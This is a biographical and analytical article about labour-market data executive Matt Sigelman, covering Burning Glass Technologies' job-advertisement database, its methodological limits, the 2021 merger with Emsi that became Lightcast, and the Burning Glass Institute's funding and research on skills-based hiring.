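# Matt Sigelman: from Burning Glass Technologies to the Burning Glass Institute

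## Building a company on job advertisements, 2002 to 2021

Matt Sigelman is president of the Burning Glass Institute, a nonprofit that studies jobs, skills and careers. From 2002 he ran Burning Glass Technologies, a company that collected job advertisements from the internet in a database and sold access to it to employers, colleges and governments. The company merged with Emsi, another labor-market data firm, in 2021 and is now called Lightcast.

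Journalists and officials cite Sigelman largely because of that database. The US government's own count of vacancies, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), comes from a sample of about 16,400 workplaces and has no breakdown by education, so a reporter can't use it to find out whether employers in Ohio have stopped asking for degrees. Job-posting data can give at least a rough answer. A firm produces these data by collecting online job advertisements, removing duplicates and coding each one by occupation, employer, place, skills and education required. More than twenty state and national governments used Burning Glass data while Sigelman was chief executive, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Matthew Sigelman*. The Burning Glass Institute's official biography, *Matt Sigelman*, describes him as frequently consulted by public officials and the global media. Such profiles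 are promotional, but a House subcommittee did call him as a witness in 2021.

### From credit cards to résumés

Sigelman earned a degree in public policy at Princeton and an MBA at Harvard. A 2018 conference biography, SXSW EDU's *Matt Sigelman*, also lists jobs at the consultancy McKinsey, the credit card company Capital One and the airline company Mesa Air Group. The Philadelphia Inquirer's 2021 profile, *Emsi Burning Glass's CEO counsels workers to train for a future*, gives the fullest account of those years. As a young consultant at McKinsey in the 1990s, he was the person in the office who knew how to use Microsoft Access, a desktop database program. He became fascinated by clients who had plenty of data but little idea what to do with it.

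One such problem concerned Capital One, which wanted to issue credit cards in India. American lenders judge applicants by their borrowing records, which they find through Social Security numbers. Such records were not available in India, so Sigelman helped devise a model that estimated creditworthiness from available data, including what people bought and how their careers had progressed. (The profile seems to place this work at McKinsey, while other biographies list Capital One as an employer.) The Inquirer traces his interest in Burning Glass to this project, which is plausible because the firm also made predictions from career histories.

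Data scientists from Carnegie Mellon University started Burning Glass in 1999, and it was a small San Diego start-up when Sigelman arrived. People sometimes wrongly introduce him as the founder. For example, the newsletter writer Nafez calls him the founder of Lightcast in *The Shifting Career Ladder*, an interview with Sigelman.

Sigelman took charge of Burning Glass in 2002 and may well have bought it, but the claim that he did rests on one Inquirer article, which describes him as "purchasing" the firm that year. A copy of his LinkedIn page at LittleSis' *Matthew Sigelman* says he became chief executive in April 2002, which supports the date but not the purchase. Lightcast's company timeline, *History*, mentions no sale. Its only Burning Glass entry for 2002 is the founding of Checktronix, a company that took in its US and Indian operations. The Inquirer's wording on deals also deserves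 some caution, because the same article says Burning Glass acquired Emsi in 2021, whereas the timeline says the investment firm KKR bought Emsi and merged the two.

Sigelman took over a recruiting tool that ranked applicants for employers who received thousands of applications for one post. According to the industry analyst Bersin in *Burning Glass Acquires EMSI*, the firm began as a résumé parsing engine, a program that splits a résumé into labelled parts. Its main product, LENS, came out in 2004 and parsed both résumés and job advertisements so that a computcould match them. By 2009 the firm's clients included Coca-Cola, Accenture and Google, according to WUKY's public radio report *How Do You Find A Job?* (2009).

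### The New York contract

The same software could also find vacancies for a job seeker. Marritz (2010) reported in *Artificial Intelligence for the Unemployed* that Minnesota began using it that way in 2007. New York's Department of Labor signed up in 2008 and became the first client for Focus, a version that Burning Glass built for state labor departments. The state had good reason to want automation, since unemployment there more than doubled between January 2007 and January 2010, according to *New York State Uses "Promising Practices" to Help Reemploy UI Claimants* by NASWA, the association of state workforce agencies.

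New York unveiled its tool in October 2009. A counselor at a state career center entered a job seeker's résumé, the program compared the whole text with the vacancies on file, and the job seeker then received a daily email with up to ten openings (Obolsky, 2009, *New York finally gets SMART*). Lisa Berger, one of the first people to try it, had spent two decades in publishing before moving into nonprofit fundraising. She got fifteen matches in five minutes, but most were corporate jobs and only one interested her. She realized that her résumé dwelt more on what she used to do than on what she wanted to do, and she planned to add more about her nonprofit work. Corporate matches are roughly what one would expect for such a résumé from software that, in Sigelman's words, was "designed to learn from past patterns of placement."

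There was little evidence that the tool got people hired. Minnesota had no hard data to share after two years. New York's labor commissioner, Patricia Smith, pointed out that with six applicants for every job, a computer could do only so much. According to a later figure, 67% of New York claimants reported matches they had not found elsewhere, but this counts leads rather than hires. The 2018 conference biography claims the firm's tools had a "substantive impact on reemployment outcomes" but cites no study. Other states were still interested, and New Jersey hired Burning Glass to rebuild its ten-year-old employment database, according to NJEDA's *Labor Dept revs its new search engine says it will help jobseekers*.

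Sigelman treats the contract as the point where his thinking changed. He told Nafez that the job centers were suddenly dealing with hundreds of highly educated people from the financial sector, and handled them one at a time. Matching people this way depends on what he calls "cosmic coincidence," in which the right job is open on the day the right person is looking. He came to think a view of the whole market would be more useful, showing where the vacancies and the workers were and which few skills separated them.

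This is a recollection from many years later, and it probably makes the story neater than it was, but the company's purchases fit it. In 2008 Burning Glass also bought EmployOn, a firm with a feed of online job advertisements. The company may first have wanted the feed to supply vacancies for its matching service, rather than to map the economy. But in 2011 it launched Labor Insight, a database that let customers search the advertisements in bulk, along with its first skills taxonomy, a standard list of skills that makes differently worded advertisements, résumés and courses comparable. A college could then look up which skills local employers were asking for, even if it had no one to place in a job.

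The firm then expanded abroad, opening in Britain in 2012 and in the Asia-Pacific region, from New Zealand, in 2013. In 2018 it bought Tabulaex, a Milan company that added job advertisements from eleven more European countries. Australia's National Centre for Vocational Education Research (NCVER) used Burning Glass data in a national report on industry skills, according to its *Internet job postings preliminary skills analysis technical paper*. KKR took a major stake in Burning Glass in 2019.

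### How an advertisement becomes data

*Understanding Online Job Ads Data* (Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov, 2014), a technical report from Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, gives the clearest outside description of the process. An invented example shows how the steps work.

Suppose a university hospital in Columbus, Ohio, needs a nurse to arrange patients' care after they go home. On March 3 it advertises on its own website for a full-time discharge coordinator with a Bachelor of Nursing and two years' experience. The advertisement lists discharge planning and keeping records in Excel among the duties, but gives no salary. The next day a large job board copies the advertisement. A week later a recruiter posts it again, leaving out the hospital's name so that applicants cannot apply to the hospital directly.

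A program called a spider visits a list of websites on a schedule and saves what it finds, in this case three advertisements for one job. If it visited only every two weeks, the data would appear to show a burst of hiring every two weeks.

*Parsing and coding.* Software then splits each text into fields, more than seventy in Burning Glass's system, and gives each a standard value. For the hospital's own version, some of them would look like this:

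| Wording in the advertisement | Field | Coded value |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge coordinator | Occupation | Registered nurse |
| University hospital | Employer, industry | The hospital; health care |
| Columbus, Ohio | Place | Columbus, Ohio |
| Bachelor of Nursing | Education | Bachelor's degree |
| Two years' experience | Experience | Two years |
| Discharge planning, Excel | Skills | Two entries in the skills taxonomy |
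| (none) | Salary | Blank |

Some of these rows are hard to fill in correctly. A parser with a fixed list that includes "Bachelor of Science" but not "Bachelor of Nursing" will get the education field wrong. The word "university" here refers to the employer, not the applicant's schooling. Burning Glass used the surrounding sentence to settle such cases. It also inferred missing information. The recruiter's version names no employer, for example, but "discharge planning" is enough to place the job in health care.

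To remove duplicates, the system compares the coded fields. It finds the same title, employer and place in the hospital's version and the job board's copy, and keeps one. The recruiter's version could survive as a second vacancy because its employer field is empty. Burning Glass said this step removed more than half of everything its spiders collected. Matching also had a sixty-day limit, so if the hospital has hired nobody and advertises again on May 10, the same job enters the data as a new one.

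### What the data show and miss

Job advertisements contain detail that surveys lack. In *How Demand for Bachelor's Degree Is Reshaping the Workforce*, for instance, Burning Glass compared the education that employers requested in advertisements with the education of people already doing the same jobs, taken from a census survey. The difference, which the firm called a "credentials gap," indicated where employers had begun asking for degrees that their existing staff did not have.

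Academic economists used the data too, including David Deming of Harvard and his co-author Noray in a 2020 *Quarterly Journal of Economics* paper on changing job skills and earnings in science and engineering careers. Sigelman has cited this work often, though not always in the same way. His written evidence to Congress, *Testimony by Mathew Sigelman, CEO Burning Glass Technologies* (Sigelman, 2021), reported that the skill base of many jobs had changed by "up to 40%" in a decade. Almost three months earlier, in an interview for *Work in Progress Episode 172* (Schindelheim, 2021), he had put the change at almost half for some occupations. Both figures describe the fastest-changing jobs, and his own figure for the average occupation was 30%.

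The largest weakness is that many jobs never appear online. Carnevale and his co-authors estimated what share of openings were advertised online in June 2013. Burning Glass had found 1.6 million new advertisements that month. Using a ratio from another data series, they assumed that new advertisements make up about 60% of all those active at any time, which put the total at around 2.7 million. JOLTS recorded 3.9 million openings that month, so roughly 70% were advertised online. Estimates for other months ranged from 60 to 70%.

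Counting online job advertisements overstates the share of jobs that require a bachelor's degree. The Georgetown researchers estimated, in what they called a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that employers advertised online 80 to 90% of openings that required at least a bachelor's degree, 30 to 40% of those for people with some college or an associate's degree, and 40 to 60% of those for high school graduates. Construction was also badly underrepresented, probably because builders still hire by word of mouth.

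Advertisements also differ from vacancies in other ways. An employer may place one advertisement for five sales representatives, or advertise without a current vacancy to see who is available before a project that starts next year. Carnevale and colleagues compared advertisements to real estate listings, which provide some information about the housing market but are not sales. They found that advertisements and official openings moved together fairly closely, with a correlation of nearly 0.75, but they could not establish a direct causal link from advertisements to openings or hiring.

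Employers also leave information out of their advertisements. About half of those in the Georgetown study stated no education requirement, so the researchers had to use census data to fill the gaps. A more recent critique, Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs*, cites an analysis in which a typical advertisement ran to about 1,000 words, with fewer than 200 of them arguably about skills. An employer that doesn't mention a skill may not need it, or may have taken it for granted.

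Coverage probably improved over time. A Burning Glass analysis on the website of the Washington State Employment Security Department used the Georgetown method and put the firm's advertisements at roughly 85% of JOLTS openings in 2016. But that figure is a ratio of two totals, so any duplicates left in the data raise it. The number of websites monitored is an even weaker guide to coverage. It rose from more than 15,000 at the time of the Georgetown report to close to 50,000 by 2021, but Carnevale and colleagues found that 501 sources had supplied 91% of the advertisements collected since 2010.

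### Whether his team invented the field

The industry calls this kind of information, updated daily from online sources, real-time labor market data. The Project on Workforce's *Matt Sigelman* (2024), a Harvard profile, says he and his team "invented the field." The institute's biography uses the word "created," and the ASU+GSV Summit's *Matt Sigelman* uses "pioneered." Galvin (2026), in *Untangling the "Cosmic Coincidence" of the Job Market*, says he spent two decades "developing" it.

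The dates contradict the stronger versions of the claim. In July 2005 the Conference Board, a business research group, launched its Help-Wanted OnLine series, a monthly count of new job advertisements, with duplicates removed, from more than 1,200 internet job boards. The first release reported just over 2 million for June, according to FloorDaily's *The Conference Board Launches New Help-Wanted …*. A separate company, Wanted Technologies, collected the data, as FloorDaily's *Online Ad Job Vacancies Up in 2006* notes. Burning Glass was then selling résumé software. It acquired its advertisement feed along with EmployOn, which was already offering "real-time search and match technology" when an earlier buyer took it over in 2006, according to Mergr's *GetTheJob Acquires EmployOn*. Burning Glass took over the collecting only in the second half of 2009, and glitches in the handover left two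 months of low counts in the series. Gad Levanon, now chief economist at Sigelman's institute, was one of the economists who spoke for the Conference Board's series in its early days, as FloorDaily's *Online Help-Wanted Index Up* shows.

"Pioneered" seems fair for a narrower part of Burning Glass's work. The company coded the skills in each advertisement, at scale, against a taxonomy that it kept extending, and sold the result in a form that a community college could use. Not every series offered that. The Australian government's Internet Vacancy Index, for example, covered occupation, skill level and location but not the skills that employers requested.

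The data remained a commercial product, however, and researchers depended on the vendor's goodwill to examine them. Carnevale and colleagues remarked that few vendors had been as open as Burning Glass. A public alternative on a similar scale appeared only recently. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, coded more than 155 million advertisements from the National Labor Exchange to build monthly figures by occupation, state and industry for 2015 to 2025.

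### The House testimony of May 2021

On May 27, 2021, weeks before the merger, Sigelman testified by video to the House subcommittee responsible for workforce policy. The subcommittee was considering how to renew the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, and the hearing was about workers who had lost their jobs. The official record is the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Reauthorization* (2022).

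He complained mainly that the system tried to place people as fast as possible and paid too little attention to whether the jobs were good or led to better ones. He also objected that it retrained people from scratch, ignoring what they already knew, which made courses longer and more expensive than necessary. Its information was also slow to update, and the federal occupational database had added "data scientist" only in 2018, about ten years after employers began hiring them. When Representative Virginia Foxx asked what was driving the mismatch between workers and vacancies, he replied that a million displaced restaurant staff "can't fill a single cybersecurity job."

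His main remedy was "skill adjacency," a method Burning Glass had developed for the World Economic Forum. It compares the skills used in a worker's old occupation with those needed in a possible new one, so that the worker trains only in what is missing. His example was a laid-off administrative assistant on about $36,000 a year, who shares many skills with a production planner on $49,000. After learning inventory management and a handful of other things, the assistant could become a production planner, and later a logistician on $78,000. He wanted federal money to favor programs that could show both this kind of overlap and local demand for the new job.

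Other proposals were administrative. People would enroll with the workforce agency when they claimed unemployment insurance, so that the agency would learn early which industries were shedding staff. Funding for training would continue after a worker found a job. Community colleges would put more effort into short vocational courses, and federal student aid would be available for courses with proven value in the labor market. Sigelman argued that about 70% of the credentials community colleges awarded were transfer degrees with little value to employers, and that only 13% of students who enrolled in transfer programs finished a four-year degree.

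The proposal that mattered most to his own company was that training programs should have to prove their worth with "real-time sources" of data on employer demand, which Burning Glass sold. His commercial interest does not make the idea wrong, and the usual alternative, tracking graduates' later careers, takes years and mostly covers degree programs. He compared such tracking to driving by the rearview mirror. A more serious objection is that online advertisements, as the Georgetown figures suggest, were weakest for jobs below the bachelor's degree, which are the jobs most short training courses prepare people for. A course for a trade that hires by word of mouth could fail such a test even if its graduates found work easily. Another witness that day, Patrick McGrew of Indiana's workforce cabinet, described a way around this. His state checked wages and demand before it approved a program,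 and afterwards checked how many people had completed the course, found jobs and earned more.

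## The 2021 merger with Emsi and the move to a nonprofit

On June 14, 2021, less than three weeks after the House hearing, Burning Glass announced it was merging with Emsi, a company based in Moscow, Idaho. Sigelman was to run the combined company. By the end of the year he had stepped down as chief executive, and by the following May he was publishing research as president of the new Burning Glass Institute.

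### An Idaho firm built on government statistics

Two University of Idaho professors, the economists Hank Robison and Kjell Christophersen, started Emsi in 2001. In the 1990s they had designed a model of what a college contributes to its local economy, and the firm's first product was a study of that kind. Oldham writes in *Emsi and Burning Glass Merger*, a post on the company's website, that the founders initially wanted to create fifty jobs, paying $50,000 on average, in the small university town of Moscow. By 2021 the firm had nearly 300 employees.

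Colleges were Emsi's customers from the start. In 2003 it released planning software for community colleges, in 2008 a career-planning tool for students, and in 2017 a service for tracking graduates' careers. Much of its skill was in making federal statistics usable. The government withholds some local employment figures to protect confidentiality. In a county with a single shipyard, for example, the figure for shipbuilding would reveal how many people the shipyard employs. Emsi estimated the missing numbers, first for the government's quarterly count of jobs and wages and later for a census series that also covers workers' race and ethnicity.

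The job site CareerBuilder owned Emsi for six years and hoped to build a platform that would show employers where to find scarce staff, according to Recruiting News Network's *Burning Glass and EMSI Merge* (2021). The plan never fully worked out, and CareerBuilder sold Emsi to Strada Education Network, a nonprofit that works on the links between education and employment. Strada had owned Emsi for three years at the time of the merger.

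### The terms, and who bought whom

*Burning Glass Technologies and Emsi Announce Merger*, a press release published in FE News, outlines the terms. KKR, already the largest investor in Burning Glass, put more money into the combined company through its Global Impact Fund, which looks for businesses that advance the United Nations' development goals. Strada gave up its investment. Its interim president, Tom Dawson, said the nonprofit had learned the value of labor market data from owning Emsi and was stepping aside so that the combined organization could grow. The companies did not disclose the price. The new company took the name Emsi Burning Glass and kept offices in Boston and Moscow, Idaho.

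Andrew Crapuchettes, who had led Emsi for about two decades, became a strategic adviser to the new board. But a week after the announcement, Recruiting News Network reported that he and another senior executive, Rob Sentz, were leaving and had posted a farewell video.

Accounts of the deal disagree about who the buyer was:

| Account | Description of the deal |
|---|---|
| The 2021 press release | Burning Glass is merging with Emsi, and KKR is investing further |
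| Recruiting News Network | Emsi is joining Burning Glass |
| Bersin | "Burning Glass Acquires EMSI" in the headline, a merger in the text |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Burning Glass acquired Emsi |
| Lightcast's timeline | KKR purchased Emsi and merged it with Burning Glass |

Lightcast itself has described the merger in more than one way. On its page *Burning Glass Technologies is now Lightcast*, it says Burning Glass merged with Emsi and doesn't mention KKR. But in an April 2022 press release, *Welcoming New CEO Chris Kibarian*, the company again said KKR had purchased Emsi.

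A purchase by KKR probably best matches how the deal was funded, since Strada was the seller and KKR was the only investor the companies named as putting in funds. It also explains the other wording, because KKR combined its new purchase with a firm it already had a stake in, which from outside would look much like Burning Glass buying a competitor.

None of these accounts calls it a merger of equals, and the top job went to someone from Burning Glass. The two sides were closer in other respects. Bersin put the combined staff at 600, so Emsi supplied roughly half. Emsi's name came first, and its main software, Analyst, absorbed Burning Glass's Labor Insight.

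### What each side's data added

The merger combined Emsi's strength in government statistics with Burning Glass's job advertisements and career histories, which Burning Glass collected daily from more than 40,000 sources in over thirty countries. For a rural community college considering a welding course, government statistics can show roughly how many people local manufacturers employ, including those hired by word of mouth, and what they pay. But those figures arrive months late and don't show which kinds of welding employers want. Job advertisements can show that, as well as which employers are hiring this month, but they miss workshops that never advertise online.

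A college with both job postings and government employment totals can see that an occupation with many workers and few advertisements probably hires offline. This partly fixes the weakness that Carnevale and his colleagues had measured in job-posting data, although the government totals still don't show what skills the unadvertised jobs require.

The companies' abilities were "complementary," as they said, but also overlapped. Emsi too collected online job advertisements and career profiles, and it had its own skills taxonomy. In 2021 it had also launched a system that reduced 39 million differently worded job titles to fewer than 100,000. The merged company therefore had two ways of coding the same advertisement and needed to settle on one. Anyone studying change over time could mistake a change in coding for the spread of a skill.

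Lightcast says combining the databases strengthened its data, and it now advertises more than 160,000 sources. That total includes government reports and pay records, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 40,000.

### Whether the merger left too few suppliers

The two companies were the leading suppliers of this kind of data, and some people worried that a single owner could raise prices until only a handful of large employers could afford it. *The Merger of Burning Glass and Emsi* (2022), a short Harvard Business School course essay from April of that year, describes this concern, but its author, who had been a customer of both firms through the McKinsey Global Institute, did not share it. The essay argues that the raw material was on public websites and computing was getting cheaper, so if the merged company charged too much, rivals would appear or customers would collect the data themselves.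 It gives no figures on prices or market share.

Bersin listed LinkedIn, job boards such as ZipRecruiter, and the specialist firms TalentNeuron and Eightfold as rivals. He expected the market to remain fragmented because it was too large and changeable for any one company to lead. Burning Glass and Emsi argued that greater scale would let them build better products.

This seems persuasive for large employers but less so for colleges and state agencies, because Bersin's list comes mostly from recruiting and corporate training, whereas Burning Glass and Emsi had both spent years building products for education. Bersin also pointed out that many companies had tried to sell skills databases and most had given up, even though IBM had spent heavily on its version. Keeping the coding up to date is evidently expensive, even if collecting the advertisements is cheap.

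A different worry in the essay was the loss of a second opinion. Before the merger, the two firms would give different lists of the year's top emerging skills, neither of them wrong, and a careful customer could compare them to see how much depended on the method. That comparison was harder to make after the merger, and the public dataset from Meisenbacher and colleagues would not appear for several years.

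### From chief executive to institute president

Sigelman ran the merged company for about half a year at most. The Philadelphia Inquirer still described him as chief executive on October 9, 2021, and according to Lightcast's 2022 release, he became chairman "late last year." His successor, Chris Kibarian, took over in April 2022. Kibarian had run a division of the staffing company Randstad that included the job board Monster, and before that the intellectual property and science business of Thomson Reuters. *Chris Kibarian*, a profile from the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, credits him with leading the integration of the two firms, so Sigelman must have stepped back before much of that work took place.

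The company renamed itself Lightcast later in 2022, while the institute kept the Burning Glass name. Andy Durman, one of the company's executives, said the new name "draws a line under the merger," according to FE News' *Emsi Burning Glass Announces New Name* (2022).

For a time Sigelman held posts at both organizations. A Conference Board biography lists him as president of the institute and chairman of Emsi Burning Glass, although its heading still gives his title as chief executive. An older ASU+GSV Summit biography lists him as chairman of Lightcast, so he kept the post at least until the company took that name. The summit's later version lists him as "previously" chairman. The public biographies do not give the month he left. The institute's own biography lists more than twenty years as chief executive and then chairman, and since he started in April 2002, this also suggests he left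 in 2022 or later.

### When the institute began

Lightcast's timeline dates the institute's creation to 2021. *Burning Glass Institute, Inc* (2024), a grant notice from Carnegie Corporation of New York, one of the institute's funders, dates it to 2022, as does a biography of Sigelman on the events site of Guild, an education company.

Tax records largely resolve the difference. The legal entity probably dates from 2021, the founding year given in Give Freely's *Burning Glass Institute*, which draws on the institute's 2022 tax filing. Its public work was under way by May 2022, when it published a report with the consultancy BCG. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled that it was tax-exempt in August 2022, according to 501c3Lookup's *Burning Glass Institute*.

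Early in his interview with Nafez, Sigelman said he had long assumed the right data would make many kinds of transformation possible. Lightcast still produced powerful data, he said, but "we are still waiting" for those transformations. Nafez then asked why he had left a company he had spent two decades building. Sigelman replied only that he had started the institute to choose a change first, such as helping more people into careers with room to advance, and then ask what data it would take.

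This is a reasonable motive for starting a research institute, but it doesn't explain why he gave up the chief executive's job so soon after taking charge of a merger. He did not address the timing in his answer to Nafez. He may have stepped down partly because the job had become mostly integration work, or because a new owner wanted a different kind of manager, but there is no public evidence for either.

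### Revenue and funders

The institute grew quickly. In 2022 it took in $2,266,294, of which $1,317,500, or 58%, was project income rather than donations. It had eleven employees and ended the year owing about $77,000 more than it owned. The filing lists pay of $400,000 for Sigelman and $251,000 for Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist.

The institute's revenue had reached $10.4 million by 2024, against a budget of $8.6 million, according to Impala's *Burning Glass Institute*, a database entry with an AI-written summary. Granted's *Burning Glass Institute* lists the same revenue, and total assets of $11.1 million. Such databases generally rely on the same IRS records, so their agreement makes a copying error less likely but doesn't independently confirm the revenue.

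The main grants appear in Grantable's *Burning Glass Institute*, which compiles them from tax filings:

| Funder | Total | Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schultz Family Foundation | $1,975,000 | 2023–2024 | General charitable goals |
| Jobs for the Future | $1,402,950 | 2023–2024 | Projects linked to Walmart and GitLab |
| Salesforce Foundation | $1,000,000 | 2025 | Education and careers for young people |
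| Gates Foundation | $829,695 | 2024 | Research and learning |
| Carnegie Corporation of New York | $750,000 | 2024 | College Comebackers initiative |
| Walmart Foundation | $400,000 | 2025 | Northwest Arkansas |
| Strada | $385,000 | 2022 | Operating grant |
| Charles Koch Foundation | $295,000 | 2024 | General operating support |

Three smaller funders bring the total to $7.4 million. The grants dated 2024 total about $4.4 million, well under half of that year's revenue. The rest of the revenue may be project fees, as in 2022, or gifts that the database does not include. According to Impala, no single funder provides half or more of the institute's revenue.

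### How independent it is

Lightcast's timeline describes the institute as "separate and not connected to Lightcast" and, in the same sentence, as a think tank for research "using Lightcast data." The first part is accurate as a matter of law. The institute is a charity with its own filings, and Sigelman's entry for 2022 shows no pay from related organizations. (IRS data also class it as "independent," but that code only means it isn't a chapter of a larger charity.)

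In practice, the institute and the company were close at first. In May, BCG (2022) announced a report on changing job skills that it had published with the institute and Emsi Burning Glass. In the announcement, the institute called itself "fully independent," a phrase it has also used in a job advertisement, Burning Glass Institute's *Program Associate / Manager*. Yet Sigelman, who co-authored the report as the institute's president, was also chairman of the company, and another co-author, Bledi Taska, was the company's chief economist. The report used more than 15 million job advertisements, the kind of data the company sold. A chairman has a duty to act in the company's interests, and Lightcast benefits when employers and officials treat job-posting data as authoritative.

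That overlap ended with his chairmanship. Reliance on Lightcast's data is a separate matter that grant records would not show, because a company can supply data free or at a discount without making a grant. Strada gave its $385,000 after it had sold Emsi, so the money is a weaker link than it may look.

Funding from employers and their foundations now deserves at least as much attention. The Schultz Family Foundation, the largest funder on record, also produces an employer rating with the institute. In its *Press Releases*, the foundation calls the rating "independent" and says it covers 1,750 major US employers. Walmart, the country's largest private employer, is probably among them, and its foundation gave the institute $400,000 in 2025. There is no evidence that a funder has changed a result, but a reader comparing Walmart's score with a competitor's would want to know about the grant.

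## Research on career histories, with Joseph Fuller and others

Much of Sigelman's work at the institute relies on career histories, which list the jobs people have held, in order. A job advertisement can show that the Columbus hospital in the earlier example wanted a nurse with a bachelor's degree, but not whom it hired. If the new discharge coordinator keeps an online profile, a researcher can see her degree, her previous employer and when she started. A few years later, the researcher can also see whether she became a manager or left for another hospital. The institute has histories like this for about 65 million US workers.

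That is well under half of the American workforce, and some kinds of worker are more likely to be missing than others. A software developer has more reason to keep a LinkedIn profile than a line cook does. Workers also write their own entries, so some exaggerate their titles and many probably leave out a job that lasted six weeks. Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Who Moves Ahead*, argued that exaggeration shouldn't distort comparisons between employers, because Walmart's staff are no more likely to exaggerate than Target's. This is reasonable for two big retailers, but less so for employers whose staff use such sites differently.

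Profiles rarely state pay, so researchers have to estimate it. Lightcast sells estimates based on a person's occupation, location and years of experience. Two accountants in Denver with ten years' experience would get the same estimate even if one's employer paid far more. Lightcast's *USA Pseudonymised Profiles* warns customers not to use the figures to compare people in the same occupation and place. The institute's own method draws on salaries that workers report to sites such as Glassdoor and on those in job advertisements. Its figures are probably weakest for employers where few people report what they earn.

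### Joseph Fuller

Sigelman's main co-author is Joseph Fuller, a professor of management practice at Harvard Business School, where he co-leads the Project on Managing the Future of Work. Fuller graduated from the school in 1981 and was a founder and the first employee of Monitor Group, a consultancy. The Burning Glass Institute's profile, *Joseph Fuller*, describes him as Monitor's long-time chief executive. According to the profile from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Joseph B. Fuller*, he was chief executive of Monitor's commercial consulting operations until 2006 and then an adviser until Deloitte bought the firm in 2012.

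Outside Harvard, he chairs the trustees of Western Governors University, an online university, and is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, according to Hakluyt's *Professor Joseph Fuller*. In 2023 he and Manjari Raman won a *Harvard Business Review* prize for an article on how companies neglect low-wage workers. The two had earlier worked on *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017), about employers that demanded a degree for jobs people had long done without one.

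Fuller is a senior fellow at the Burning Glass Institute and co-leads Harvard's Project on Workforce, where Sigelman was a visiting fellow in 2024 and is now a senior adviser. Harvard's involvement in a joint report is therefore less of an outside check than it might seem.

### What employers advertised

In February 2022 Fuller, Sigelman and four co-authors reported in the Burning Glass Institute's *The Emerging Degree Reset* that employers had begun dropping degree requirements. They used more than 51 million job advertisements from 2017 and from 2019 to March 2021 to calculate the share in each occupation that asked for at least a bachelor's degree. They excluded occupations where the share was below 25% or above 90%, and classed the rest as middle-skill if it was 50% or less and high-skill if it was higher. Between 2017 and 2019, 46% of the middle-skill occupations and 31% of the high-skill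 ones had a "material" fall in degree requirements.

The threshold for a "material" fall was low, at just over 5%, apparently measured against the starting share rather than in percentage points. Human resources assistants were included because the share of advertisements for the job that asked for a degree fell from 33.0% to 31.3%. Other changes were much larger. The share for insurance sales agents fell from 62% to 41%, while employers mentioned communication skills more often. The authors inferred that many employers had been using the degree as a proxy for such skills.

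They also tried to judge whether the change would last. They called the fall in degree requirements structural in the 63% of occupations where it began before the pandemic, and cyclical in the 27% where it began only in 2020. The change looks less permanent when measured by advertisements instead of occupations, because cyclical falls affected about 548,000 advertisements and structural ones about 363,000. For example, employers short of intensive care nurses asked for a degree in 23% of advertisements in 2020, down from 35% a year earlier, and could easily have restored the requirement.

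The authors projected that another 1.4 million jobs could open to people without degrees over five years. They also noted that companies had announced more change than they had made. Intel had said it would relax its requirements, yet the share of its IT advertisements asking for a degree rose from 87% in 2017 to 96% in 2021. Even at IBM, which had gone furthest in relaxing requirements, the share rose from 21% to 29%. Some of the press was less cautious, and Taska (2023), in *More Clarity Means More Opportunity*, complained that coverage of the report he had co-written presented a zero-sum choice.

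### Whom they hired

Career histories let researchers check whether dropping degree requirements from job advertisements had changed anyone's chances of being hired. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024), in *Skills-Based Hiring*, began with 316 million advertisements posted since 2012 and kept those from large firms, which posted more than 500 a year. They treated each occupation at each firm as a separate "role," so accountants at Target were one role and accountants at Walmart another. This gave them 769,980 roles, of which about 27,000 had required a degree and stopped doing so between 2014 and 2023. The institute's career histories contained enough hires from before and after the change for 11,332 of these roles, which the researchers compared with similar roles at similar firms.

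After employers dropped the requirement for a bachelor's degree, the share of new hires without one rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

The report's best-known figure, 97,000 people a year, extends this result to the whole country. About 3.6% of roles had dropped a degree requirement. If those roles account for the same share of the 77 million hires American employers make each year, that is roughly 2.8 million hires. About 3.5% of those is 97,000, or fewer than one in 700 of all hires. The estimate is rough because it assumes that employers fill these roles at an average rate, and it applies a result from large firms to small ones.

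Nearly all the change came from 37% of the firms, including Walmart, Apple and General Motors, which on average hired 18% more people without degrees into these roles. Hiring barely changed at 45% of firms, including Amazon and Bank of America. The other 18%, such as Nike and Delta, hired more people without degrees at first, then returned to their old pattern. Sigelman and his co-authors attribute much of this to hiring managers, who choose between real candidates under pressure to fill a post and may still prefer the one with a degree. But the firms that changed least had started with somewhat more hires without degrees, so some of them may have had less room to improve.

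These results are consistent with the 2022 report, since employers did remove the requirement from many more advertisements. But they show that the report's projection meant little for workers. The projected 1.4 million jobs over five years come to 280,000 a year, nearly three times the number of people who were getting such jobs according to the 2024 estimate.

Part of the apparent fall in degree requirements also came from a change in which jobs employers advertised. The Project on Workforce cites an institute analysis in which the share of all advertisements requiring a degree dropped from 51% in 2017 to 44% in 2021, a period that ended with a surge in warehouse and delivery work. When Sigelman and colleagues held the mix of occupations constant, they found a fall of only 3.6% between 2014 and 2023.

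The 2024 report also made a business case for skills-based hiring, which is harder to assess. Workers without degrees who moved into these roles gained about 25% in estimated pay, or $12,400 a year, and 58% of them stayed for two years, compared with 48% of colleagues with degrees. But people usually change jobs for better pay, and the 25% figure doesn't show how much more these workers earned than they would have elsewhere. They may also have stayed longer because other employers still wanted a degree.

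Job advertisements can also make a company seem less open to workers without degrees than it is. The institute's later Skillability Index, outlined in the Burning Glass Institute's *Research*, has a category, "Quiet Reformers," for companies that hire many people without degrees while still asking for degrees in their advertisements. Progress toward skills-based hiring remained slow in 2026. Fortune's *HR won't stop talking about skills-based hiring. So why isn't it happening?* (2026) reported a University of Phoenix survey in which 53% of employers said they had no standardized hiring practices.

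### Ranking employers by what happens to their workers

In 2022 the institute, Fuller's Managing the Future of Work project and the Schultz Family Foundation launched the American Opportunity Index, which ranks large employers by how their workers fare. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, co-wrote the 2023 edition. He also combined nine published indicators into a measure of how hard it is for employers to find staff.

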